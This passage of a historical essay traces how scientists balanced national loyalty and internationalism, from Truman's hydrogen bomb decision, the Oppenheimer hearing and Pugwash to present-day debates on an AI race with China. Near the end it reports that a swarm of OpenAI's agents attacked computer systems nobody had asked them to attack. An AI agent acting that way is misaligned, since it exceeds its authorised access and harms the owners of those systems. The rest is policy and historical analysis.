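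The Soviet atomic test was the main cause of Truman's decision, since it started the Commission's review and gave the Joint Chiefs their argument. HISTORY.com's *Truman announces development of H-bomb* (2010) names Klaus Fuchs's exposure as a second cause, but the dates make this doubtful. Fuchs confessed to a British security officer at Harwell on 24 January, and the police arrested him on 2 February, two days after the announcement. There is no good evidence that Truman knew of the confession when he decided. The confession may have mattered more in early March, when, according to The New York Review of Books, Truman issued a secret order for an all-out effort. Fuchs had taken part in early work on the Super at Los Alamos, so officials had reason to fear that the Soviet Union had a head start.

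The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet test of August 1953 used some fusion, but the explosion was no bigger than the largest American fission bomb could produce. The Soviet Union did not test a design that could be enlarged without limit until November 1955. If the Americans had waited for the 1953 test and then worked as fast as they did, they would have had the weapon around mid-1956, less than a year after the Soviets. The committee majority was therefore wrong about the Soviet timetable but had a good case that the United States could safely have waited. This calculation assumes that American designers would have had the same good ideas on a later schedule, and that a Soviet lead of some months would not have tempted Stalin's successors to exploit it.

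### Hans Bethe changes course

Hans Bethe, a refugee from Nazi Germany, had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. When Teller tried to recruit him for the hydrogen bomb project in October 1949, Bethe was tempted, but talks with two friends persuaded him that a war fought with such weapons would not be worth winning. In February 1950 he and eleven other physicists publicly asked the government to promise never to use the bomb first. That spring he wrote an article against it for *Scientific American*. The Atomic Energy Commission objected to some technical passages and had about 3,000 copies of the issue burned.

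Bethe began to help with the calculations after the Korean War broke out in June 1950, partly in the hope of proving that the bomb could not work. Teller's original design looked increasingly unworkable, but early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a way to compress the fusion fuel with the energy of a separate fission bomb. Bethe concluded that the weapon was now feasible and that Soviet physicists could find the same idea. He spent much of 1952 at Los Alamos working on it.

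Bethe later gave two more reasons, that somebody else would have done the work if he had refused and that by staying close to Los Alamos he might still be a force for disarmament. He also said he still felt he had done the wrong thing. The first reason is weak because it could justify joining almost any project. The second is better, and Bethe's later career gives it some support. But his moral objection in 1949 was to what the weapon would do to people, and Teller and Ulam's discovery had not changed that.

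Oppenheimer changed his position on the hydrogen bomb too. He favoured research on it in 1945, opposed a crash programme in 1949 and supported building it in 1951 (Wellerstein, 2022, *Oppenheimer*).

### Sakharov on the Soviet side

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who contributed most to the Soviet hydrogen bomb, joined the research in the summer of 1948, when his teacher Igor Tamm formed a group to study the weapon. Soviet research had therefore begun well before Truman's decision. In his *Memoirs* (1990), Sakharov recalls believing that the work was essential because the world would be safer if neither side had a monopoly. He had lived through the war with Germany and thought of himself as a soldier in a scientific war. He later found that his outlook had been close to a mirror image of Teller's.

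Sakharov was also sure that the Soviet Union would not have matched American restraint. He wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do, and would have taken an American renunciation for either a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on. This is the strongest testimony against the committee's hope of leading by example, especially because it comes from a man who later gave up his career to campaign for disarmament and human rights. But he was a junior physicist in 1949 with no part in Stalin's deliberations, so he was relying on his judgment of his rulers' character.

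If Sakharov was right, a pledge of the kind Fermi and Rabi proposed would have failed while Stalin lived. But the majority had also argued that the United States could hold back even if the Soviet Union did not, and his testimony is not evidence against that argument. It also does not show what would have happened after Stalin died in March 1953, before the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen device.

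### The hearing of 1954

Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in summer 1953. The online history *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* traces his hostility to Oppenheimer through a series of disputes, including a 1949 congressional hearing where Oppenheimer humiliated him over the export of radioactive isotopes. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The FBI thought many of his points were distorted. But Eisenhower's staff feared that Senator McCarthy would use the case against them, and the president suspended Oppenheimer's clearance on 3 December.

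Kenneth Nichols, who as a colonel had passed Szilard's petition to Groves, was now the Commission's general manager. Most of the charges he sent Oppenheimer dealt with communist friends and donations between 1938 and 1943. In the last charge, Nichols accused Oppenheimer of opposing the hydrogen bomb on moral and practical grounds, continuing to oppose it after Truman's decision, and persuading other scientists not to work on it.

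Strauss picked the three-man board, chaired by Gordon Gray, a former Secretary of the Army, which heard forty witnesses in April and May 1954. The FBI illegally recorded Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed the results to Strauss and the opposing counsel. The counsel could also declassify a document on the spot and confront a witness with it. Teller testified that Oppenheimer was loyal, but said he would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more".

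The most damaging evidence came from Oppenheimer himself. In late 1942 or early 1943 his friend Haakon Chevalier, who taught French at Berkeley, had sounded him out about passing information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to report the approach, withheld Chevalier's name and invented details. He admitted at the hearing that he had lied to a security officer.

The board found no disloyalty and praised his unusual ability to keep secrets, but recommended by two votes to one against restoring his clearance. It distinguished loyalty, which concerns a person's allegiance, from security risk, which concerns whether trusting that person is safe. The distinction is sound, because a loyal official can be careless or open to blackmail. An executive order of 1953 required that each appointment be "clearly consistent" with national security, and the majority ruled that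 any doubt must count against the individual, as Time's *THE ATOM* reported.

The majority then stretched the idea of risk well beyond the protection of secrets. They found Oppenheimer's conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme "sufficiently disturbing" to doubt whether he should be employed again. They accepted that he had not openly opposed the project after Truman's decision, but held that it would have moved faster if he had supported it enthusiastically "either before or after" that decision. By including the period before it, they made his 1949 advice part of the case, although the commissioners at the time had asked for that advice. Ward Evans, a chemist and the third member, wrote that Oppenheimer had not hindered the bomb's development.

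On 29 June the commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one, just before the clearance would have lapsed anyway. Strauss and two others found "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character, citing the Chevalier story and his continuing contact with communists. They wrote in their joint opinion (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954) that neither they nor the Gray board had attached importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate. The claim about the board is very hard to reconcile with the board's own words.

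The two remaining commissioners disagreed about what loyalty means. Murray (1954), in *Concurring Opinion of Commissioner Thomas E. Murray*, defined it as exact obedience to security rules and was therefore the only commissioner to call Oppenheimer disloyal. Yet he gave the clearest defence of dissent, writing that a government may command a citizen's service but not his enthusiasm. Smyth (1954), in *Dissenting Opinion of Henry de Wolf Smyth*, thought the only question was whether Oppenheimer might reveal secrets, and eleven years of surveillance had produced no sign that he ever had. Smyth called the Chevalier lie inexcusable but added that the security system was "nothing to worship".

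On 16 December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules in ways that affected the fairness of the case. She did not rule on the merits. Wellerstein considers the hearing a sham and a political character assassination, but thinks a fair one would probably also have ended in revocation, because few security systems let people keep a clearance after lying to security officers. His view is persuasive, and it makes the hearing a less clear example of punishment for dissent. The lie gave Oppenheimer's enemies a case against him, but they had known about it for years and acted only after he opposed them on policy.

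### Influence after opposition

Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, asked how any scientist could risk advising the government if a later board might weigh "the degree of his enthusiasm for some official program". The Federation of American Scientists and most of the scientific staff at Los Alamos still supported Oppenheimer publicly, but others were more careful. Wellerstein knows a man who tried to organise a protest as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1954, and whose professors told him to keep his head down. The hearing's full effect is impossible to measure because an adviser who softens a report for fear of the consequences rarely leaves evidence of it.

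The other seven signatories of the 1949 advice kept their clearances. The membership list in *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952) shows that five of the eight, including Oppenheimer, still sat on the committee early in 1952. Rabi, who had called the weapon evil, succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman and opened a meeting on 27 May 1954, the day the Gray board submitted its findings (minutes of the General Advisory Committee, 1954). Opposing the hydrogen bomb was evidently not enough to end a career. Oppenheimer was more exposed because he had a compromising past, powerful enemies and more influence than the others.

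Oppenheimer kept his influence for three years after losing the argument over the hydrogen bomb. He contributed to studies that favoured smaller battlefield weapons and stronger air defences, both of which annoyed the Air Force. In early 1953 Eisenhower was very impressed by a report from a panel Oppenheimer chaired. The report urged the government to be candid with Americans about the arms race. Strauss was appalled, and seems to have wanted Oppenheimer out because people in power still listened to him.

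The opponents had much less success with the hydrogen bomb itself. In 1952 Vannevar Bush urged Acheson to postpone the first test and seek an agreement with Moscow that neither side would test, but the test went ahead. Bethe had more success later, when he joined Eisenhower's scientific advisers and helped make the technical case that a ban on nuclear tests could be verified. His work on the bomb probably made him more credible to officials, though Rabi also advised Eisenhower without having changed his mind as Bethe had.

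Sakharov found that even a highly valued insider could be excluded from policy decisions. At a banquet after the successful test of 1955, he proposed a toast to the hope that such bombs would never explode over cities. The marshal in charge replied with a coarse joke, which Sakharov took to mean that scientists should make the weapons and leave their use to others. In 1961 he objected to new tests in a note to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who rebuked him in front of senior officials and scientists. Sakharov kept his post and privileges until 1968, when the authorities barred him from secret work after his essay calling for cooperation between the two blocs appeared abroad.

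## Pugwash and scientists' contacts across the Cold War

Sakharov's appeal for cooperation between the blocs reached readers abroad in 1968. Leo Szilard had wanted to make a similar appeal directly to Stalin in 1947. Because the Logan Act, an American law, restricts private diplomacy, he wrote to the Attorney General, Tom Clark, on 25 October to ask for permission to send a private letter. He hoped that a prominent person known to Stalin would deliver it, and offered in that case to postpone publishing it, probably indefinitely. Szilard reprinted part of this request in *To Stalin*.

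Clark refused, and Holles (1947), a Chicago radio newsman, told listeners that nobody had explained why. Szilard then published his letter to Stalin in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Clark's refusal left Szilard with a public appeal, which Stalin could more easily dismiss as propaganda.

In the letter Szilard suggested that Stalin speak to the American people by radio, perhaps once a month, and describe a settlement that would let the two economic systems coexist. Truman would get the same access to Soviet listeners. Stalin could protect his bargaining position by presenting the offer as a whole and asking for something in return whenever Washington wanted a point changed. The plan depended on Stalin wanting a lasting peace and on American voters being able to change their government's policy. Szilard admitted that Russians might not believe voters had that power, but he said much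 less about why Stalin, as a dictator, would let Truman address Soviet citizens every month.

Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin*, expected readers to call Szilard naive. In reply, he cited Fermi's definition of a miracle as an event with a 10% chance of happening, and invited critics to find a more likely miracle.

Szilard's plan proved less useful than his complaint, in the same letter, that Americans and Russians who did not have to represent their governments never exchanged ideas. He thought atomic scientists might help to change that. By 1960 he was corresponding with Khrushchev, and Soviet and American scientists were preparing informal talks. This time he kept officials informed. Szilard (1960) promised William Foster, a former deputy defence secretary who already had copies of the correspondence, that he would suggest the organisers keep Foster up to date. A year later Smirnovsky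 (1961), a Soviet diplomat in Washington, thanked Szilard for a letter and gift that had reached Khrushchev through Alexander Topchiev of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Logan Act was still in force, but Stalin was dead and scientists had by then built a regular channel between the blocs.

### The manifesto and the first conference

Rotblat (2001) writes in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that Soviet and Western scientists had hardly any contact under Stalin. After Stalin died in March 1953, Rotblat and Rabinowitch began to plan a conference, but Bertrand Russell acted first. Russell and Rotblat had met in April 1954 on a BBC programme about an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll. Rotblat then studied the fallout that landed on a Japanese fishing boat and its 23 crew. He concluded that the bomb had three stages: fission set off fusion, which set off more fission. The last stage produced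 an enormous amount of radioactive debris, a fact that American officials were trying to hide but that Rotblat had worked out from open evidence, without leaking anything.

Russell drafted a warning and asked eminent scientists to sign it. Bohr declined. Einstein agreed, and his signature was waiting at Russell's Paris hotel on the day Russell learned that Einstein had died. Russell wanted signatories from the left and the right, but none of the eleven was Soviet, and only Leopold Infeld of Poland came from a communist country.

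On 9 July 1955 Russell read out the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955) in London, with Rotblat in the chair. The signatories wrote that they were speaking "not as members of this or that nation" but as human beings, and asked readers to put aside their feelings about communism for the moment. Their argument was purely cosmopolitan, and they asked nobody to break a law or reveal a secret. They also gave governments little idea of what to do next, leaving that to scientists, who were to "assemble in conference" and assess the danger.

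The conference took two years to arrange. Russell's group planned to meet in New Delhi in December 1956, but he called the meeting off after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. The group then turned to Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist born in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Within days of the manifesto, Eaton had written offering to pay for a meeting there. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash in July 1957. Russell stayed at home and sent a recording, according to McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference*.

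About 70% of the participants were physicists, and several had already faced the conflict between internationalism and national loyalty. Rabinowitch had drafted the Franck Report, Szilard had organised the 1945 petition, and Rotblat had left Los Alamos. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, one of four people from the Soviet Union, had advised his government's delegation during the 1946 negotiations. The participants broadly agreed and set up a committee to arrange more conferences, although the organisers had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement.

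Participants came in a personal capacity. The organisers kept the press out, and at later conferences participants could use what they had heard but not say who had said it. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe how carefully the committee managed this informality. It chose every guest, and someone who had attended once might not be invited again. It also set aside small rooms for unplanned conversations and filled the free hours with picnics, concerts and walks.

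Eaton was publicly friendly with Khrushchev and compared the FBI with the Gestapo on American television. The American participants wanted to look neutral, so they eventually refused his money.

### How unofficial dialogue should work

Szilard thought the first meeting was a very important experiment but refused to sign its public statement because he found the passage on stopping bomb tests misleading. In a memorandum written that July, Szilard (1957) complained that drafting the statement had taken up much of the meeting, and described a better use for such meetings. He wrote that when a statesman says something, people ask why he said it, whereas scientists in a discussion need only ask whether it is true.

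Technical facts are a good place to begin, because physicists can check the same calculation whatever they think of each other's governments. Participants can then try out ideas that would be risky in official talks, since a professor who mentions a possible concession doesn't commit a government to it, as a diplomat partly would. Szilard also thought governments often sacrificed a shared goal because each tried to approach it by steps that gave it a temporary advantage. Unofficial participants could look for steps that favoured neither side, which the planners of 1946 had failed to find.

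The ideas then have to reach someone who can act on them. Szilard proposed inviting about twenty scientists and some observers with government connections. The observers might not feel free to say what they thought, but they could pass on what they learned. He wanted the participants to agree in advance on the nature of the closing communiqué so that nobody would waste time negotiating its wording.

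In theory, scientists' contacts across the Cold War required people who were independent enough to speak honestly and well connected enough to be heard. Few people had both qualities. Rotblat and Rabinowitch could criticise their governments, but officials in London and Washington distrusted them. The Soviet state chose delegates it considered reliable, briefed them beforehand and debriefed them afterwards. These delegates were close to the Kremlin, so they had better access to power than most of their Western colleagues. A Soviet delegate who seemed to be thinking aloud might have been delivering a message. This made free enquiry with him difficult, but it made him useful to anyone who wanted to learn what Moscow might accept.

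Rotblat recalled that the Soviet Academy sent its best scientists and that they spoke their minds whether or not they agreed with official policy. Kraft and Sachse are more sceptical. They find that delegates constantly took up national positions. They call the belief that scientists could suspend their allegiances a myth, although one that helped bring people into the talks and keep them there.

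An episode from 1960 supports both accounts. Topchiev formally asked the Pugwash committee to send delegates to a disarmament congress the Soviet government was planning in Moscow. Rotblat opposed the request because he thought the congress was obvious propaganda, and the committee turned it down. Topchiev then took him aside and thanked him warmly. If Rotblat's memory is right, Topchiev did what his government required and was glad to fail, because he knew Pugwash would be worthless to Moscow if the West stopped trusting it.

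Many in the West distrusted Pugwash at first. Critics called the Western participants communists or dupes of Soviet propaganda, and the suspicion was reasonable, since the Soviet government did try to use them. After a conference in Moscow in 1960, Western governments began sending their own advisers. Rotblat says these governments then tried to use Pugwash too.

### The black boxes and the test ban of 1963

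The best evidence that Pugwash influenced governments comes from the negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Other countries can detect tests in the air or under water from far away, but underground explosions can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government regarded such visits as spying.

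Governments had already officially assigned scientists to work on detecting nuclear tests. The National Security Archive describes a Conference of Experts in Geneva in summer 1958, which Eisenhower, Macmillan and Khrushchev had agreed to sponsor. The experts studied detection by air samples, sound, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals. So unofficial dialogue was only one of the ways technical advice reached the negotiators.

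In September 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed a large network of sealed, automatic seismic stations, which soon became known as black boxes. An international authority would check the boxes periodically and analyse the records, so it would get data from inside the Soviet Union without stationing foreigners there. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the United States had earlier suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to staffed control posts. Pugwash's contribution was a joint proposal by scientists from both sides.

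The proposal reached Kennedy and Khrushchev that autumn. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy agreed that the recent conference had produced "some interesting suggestions" and singled out those of two British scientists, Edward Bullard and William Penney, who had directed the design of Britain's atomic bomb. Kennedy added that his own scientists thought many more stations would be needed than the two or three Khrushchev had mentioned. Macmillan told the House of Commons that the boxes might reduce the number of unidentified tremors but could not remove the need for verification.

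In letters he exchanged with Kennedy that winter, Khrushchev agreed to relocate two of the automatic stations as Kennedy wished, but they could not agree on inspections. Khrushchev offered two or three a year, while the Americans never asked for fewer than seven. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The black boxes were meant for underground tests, so they were not needed for the treaty.

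The documents therefore prove that an idea from Pugwash entered the correspondence between Kennedy and Khrushchev, a claim very few groups of private citizens could make. They do not show that the idea helped produce the treaty. It may have kept the two men talking about verification, but others were helping with that too. The magazine editor Norman Cousins, for example, acted as an unofficial courier between them from October 1962 to August 1963.

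Participants have claimed more. In its newsletter, Pugwash (1964) had "little doubt" that its conferences had inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal that the great powers keep a minimum deterrent during an intermediate stage of disarmament. As evidence, it cited a talk at a conference in August 1962 and another at a conference in 1963. The 1963 talk came too late to have inspired the proposal. The 1962 talk could have, but a resemblance between ideas discussed at Pugwash and by governments is weak evidence of influence when both were following the same negotiations.

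The black-box proposal also fits badly with what participants said about how Pugwash worked best. Freeman Dyson attended both of the 1962 conferences in England, and his *Pugwash 1962* (1962) reports that everyone who went to both found the small, informal one in Cambridge much more useful than the large, formal one in London. But the proposal was made in September, and *Notes on COSWA IX and X* (1963), a private account written for a limited audience, dates the Cambridge meeting entirely to August, so the proposal apparently came from London.

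### Missile defences and the treaty of 1972

In his memorandum of 1957 Szilard had wanted scientists to discuss what could upset a stalemate in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. Missile defences soon became the main example. Suppose a country wants *R* of its warheads to get through after an attack, and the enemy's defences can stop a fraction *d* of them. It then needs

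*N* = *R* / (1 − *d*)

surviving warheads. If the defences stop half, it needs twice as many as before, and if they stop nine-tenths, it needs ten times as many. A country that builds defences may therefore provoke its rival into building more missiles. In a crisis, it might also be tempted to strike first, because its defences would work best against the few missiles that survived.

Many Soviet officials found the argument against missile defenses perverse, because defending one's own people seemed obviously right. The American electrical engineer Jack Ruina and physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented it to Soviet colleagues at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964 but did not immediately persuade them. By 1972 the Soviet government had accepted a treaty that limited each country to two defended sites.

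Some participants believe that the Americans taught the Soviets to see missile defence their way. According to Spencer's *The impact of Pugwash*, Rotblat credited two Soviet participants, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with shaping their country's policy on missile defences. This is plausible because both had access to officials, but there is little detailed evidence. In *Reflections 1957-2003*, Ruth Adams, who had attended thirty Pugwash meetings, was asked about a meeting in Sochi where important changes concerning the treaty had supposedly happened, but she had not been there.

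Kraft and Sachse cite a study by Bernd Kubbig, who called the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers" in the approach to the treaty. This claim is more modest than saying they changed Soviet policy, and easier to accept. The Soviet government also had other reasons to change its mind, including the cost of defences and the prospect of an American system. In 1967 Sakharov, who worked in isolation from the conferences, had secretly advised Soviet leaders to accept a mutual halt.

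Pugwash's influence is hard to judge, partly because its leaders preferred to speak in person or by telephone and left few records. Many government files also remain secret. Kraft and Sachse suggest paying less attention to influence and treating the organisation's long life as a sign of its usefulness. That may suit historians, but it does not help a scientist decide whether unofficial dialogue is worth the effort, since an organisation can also last for decades because its members enjoy it.

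The American experts in the dispute over missile defences have also been criticised for their ties to weapons makers. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) summarises a book of the same name by Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard. Wilson argues that academics and think-tank experts advised the government, campaigned for arms control in public and worked for weapons makers in private. He describes a "doctrine of development without deployment", under which an expert could oppose fielding a weapon but support further research on it and be paid for that research.

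Wilson's most striking example is an article against missile defence that Hans Bethe and the physicist Richard Garwin published in *Scientific American* in 1968. According to Matias, Wilson found that their draft had supported missile defence and that the magazine's editors coaxed them into opposing it. Both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time. Later scientists who took them as models of independent criticism did not know this.

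Taking contract money does not make a scientist's calculations wrong. Bethe and Garwin argued that an attacker could defeat interceptors with cheap decoys, and any physicist could check that. Funding matters more when experts use a term like "stability", which they could define in ways that favoured continued research, and readers had a right to know about it. But weapons work also gave Americans the technical knowledge and official contacts that Szilard wanted in his observers. Excluding everyone with such ties would have left Pugwash with little to pass on to governments, so it would have been better to disclose them.

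### Refusing missile-defence money

In the 1980s thousands of American scientists pledged to refuse research money from the Strategic Defense Initiative. The program grew out of President Reagan's announcement in March 1983 that the United States would look for a way to make nuclear missiles useless, and it offered research contracts to universities. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating the pledges in 1985.

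The signers called the programme ill-conceived and dangerous. They argued that no defence could protect the American population reliably enough against a Soviet attack, and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race and endanger the 1972 treaty. They also thought the government wanted well-known universities involved partly to win over Congress, so anyone who took the money would be lending the programme their university's prestige. They therefore promised not to seek or accept its funds, and encouraged others to do the same.

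By May 1986 about 6,500 people had signed, including some 3,700 professors and senior researchers and more than half of the faculty in the country's twenty leading physics departments. Signing broke no law and revealed no secret, and unlike Rotblat in 1944, the signers could say publicly why they were refusing. Many also gave up little by signing, because they had never depended on military money.

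The pledge did not leave the programme short of researchers. Most of its money went to companies and government laboratories, and its managers received more proposals from universities than they could fund. The signers had more effect on the political argument, because officials could no longer suggest that academic physicists broadly supported the plan. Congress gave the programme about a third less than Reagan requested for 1987, but members had other reasons to cut it, including the federal deficit. Also in 1987, the American Physical Society published a study by experts with access to classified information, who concluded that it would take a decade or more of research just to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could do the job. Supporters of the programme could dismiss the pledge as politics, but the study was much harder to dismiss.

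### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

While the pledges were circulating, other American scientists arranged to monitor nuclear testing from inside the Soviet Union, something governments had failed to agree on since the 1950s. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to follow. The Reagan administration declined, partly saying it could not verify a ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near each country's main test site. By July American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the Soviet site.

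The group's project fit Szilard's theory better than most of the Pugwash conferences did, although the group was not part of Pugwash. The question was technical, the Americans could not commit their government to anything, and their main Soviet partner, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, had direct access to Mikhail Gorbachev. The project was also a small example of the openness Bohr had wanted.

The recordings bore on an American accusation of cheating. A treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and seismologists estimate the yield *Y* of an explosion from its magnitude *m* with a formula of the form

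*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the rock. Seismic waves travel more efficiently through the old, hard rock of eastern Kazakhstan than through the rock under Nevada. If *b* is 0.75 and an analyst uses a value of *a* that is too low by 0.3, the estimated yield comes out about 2.5 times too high. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like an illegal one of about 375. The measurements in Kazakhstan strengthened the case that some of the alleged violations were errors of this sort.

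When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the Soviet military required the Americans to switch off their instruments during the explosions. The Americans could use the stations to study the rock and record earthquakes, but not to observe the nearby tests.

A private group placed instruments near a secret site with the Soviet leadership's approval. Supporters have credited the project with opening the way for the on-site inspections in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It may have made inspection seem less threatening to Soviet officials, but Gorbachev was moving towards inspection for several reasons and had already accepted it in a European agreement on military exercises in September 1986. The project did not quickly change American policy on testing, and the United States continued its tests until 1992.

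### The Nobel Prize and the present organisation

Rotblat and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in international politics and, in the longer run, to eliminate them. Pugwash had been nominated twice in the 1960s without success. The award recognised four decades of work, but the committee had no special evidence of what that work had changed. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* asserts that certain quiet conversations at the conferences influenced the course of history. Letters between two heads of government support a limited version of this claim for the black boxes. The only evidence for most of the other conversations is the participants' recollections.

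Pugwash still holds meetings and runs programmes on nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, regional security, and science and security. Its news for July and August 2026 includes a workshop in Yerevan on European security and one in Rome on AI and nuclear weapons. American and Chinese AI scientists have begun their own unofficial dialogues.

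## What AI researchers have done when the loyalties conflict

Many AI researchers who support talks with Chinese colleagues also want their own country, or democracies in general, to stay ahead of China. They can combine these aims more easily than physicists could in 1945, because they work in peacetime. But many of them work for frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models of their time. Several of the sharpest disputes since 2018 have been between staff and their company, or between a company and its government.

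### The case for a national lead

*Situational Awareness*, a set of essays Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, made the best-known early case for an American lead in AI. Aschenbrenner had worked on a safety team at OpenAI, which dismissed him that April over an alleged leak. He said the document contained nothing sensitive, and that the company had earlier warned him for telling its board that it was poorly protected against Chinese espionage. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

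Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, speeding up progress and leading to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In his chapter summaries, reprinted in Bmann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that American laboratories were nonetheless giving their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". He wanted the laboratories to guard their secrets far more closely and expected the government to take over the work. He also proposed a pact among close allies, modelled on Roosevelt and Churchill's agreement on the bomb.

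Aschenbrenner also wanted the lead to make AI safer. A country two years ahead could spend some of that time learning to control its systems, but a country only two months ahead would not risk losing its lead to do so. Once the lead was secure, he wanted to offer China and other countries a share of the benefits if they accepted limits.

Aschenbrenner thought history might remember the few people who saw all this coming "like Szilard and Oppenheimer and Teller". The comparison is odd, since those three disagreed about nearly everything after 1945. Critics replied that he was helping to create the race he described, because Chinese officials could also read his essays. He also gave little reason to think China would accept an offer designed to keep it behind. His view of the stakes made compromise harder still. In an interview quoted in Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he said they included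 "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP survives".

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, wants democracies as a group to lead. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026), he ranked the actors most likely to use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, but also listed democracies and AI companies, including Anthropic. He wrote that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He compared selling China the chips needed for advanced AI with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

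That June Amodei called for a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making equipment, deny them to adversaries and defend one another with AI. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a country three years behind to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Other countries could join the coalition if they met its standards, and he hoped all of them eventually would.

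Much of this argument is cosmopolitan. Amodei wrote that the Chinese people were the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. Groves had defended American power to Compton in similar terms, but Amodei also said what his own side must not do. His company, Anthropic, has sometimes put the case more simply, as when Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on its behalf that AI companies have a responsibility "to put America's national security first". That statement of national loyalty fits Amodei's reasoning only while American policy stays within the limits he described.

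In September 2026 Amodei changed his mind about the pace of AI development. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had begun to accelerate its own development. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside every frontier company, having companies in democracies agree on limits, and seeking coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

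Critics attacked the plan from opposite directions. Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that it would benefit China. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser objected that nobody could expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser cited a study in which hostile descriptions of a rival made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but acknowledged that the study did not cover political leaders. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but asked which capabilities a country had to lead in, by how much and for how long.

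I think export controls are a bigger obstacle than Amodei's language. In September he wrote that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". China would then be agreeing to go slowly while it was behind. It might still agree if its leaders feared losing control of AI more than losing the race, but the plan depends on that fear, which Amodei can do little to create.

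### The case for restraint across borders

In 2023 hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, as well as Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the Chinese scientists Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin. The statement didn't commit them to anything, which is partly why people who disagreed about China could all sign it.

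Later appeals asked for more. The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN* reports that more than 200 scientists, Nobel laureates and former leaders launched the "Global Call for AI Red Lines" in September 2025, urging governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. A year later, according to Yang (2026) in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, a summit between Trump and Xi produced a formal dialogue and an American proposal for reporting serious incidents, both far short of binding limits.

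The superintelligence statement of October 2025, organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American group, went further than either. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed, and the number of signatories eventually passed 100,000, most of them members of the public. The heads of the leading American AI companies did not sign. The statement does not mention countries, because it opposed anyone building superintelligence and so did not need to address who should build it first.

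Few campaigners dwell on the harm a ban would do to the country in the lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty published the next month, is an exception. It acknowledges that the plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. Its authors still prefer the plan because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. They state these drawbacks openly, so a reader like Aschenbrenner can weigh them.

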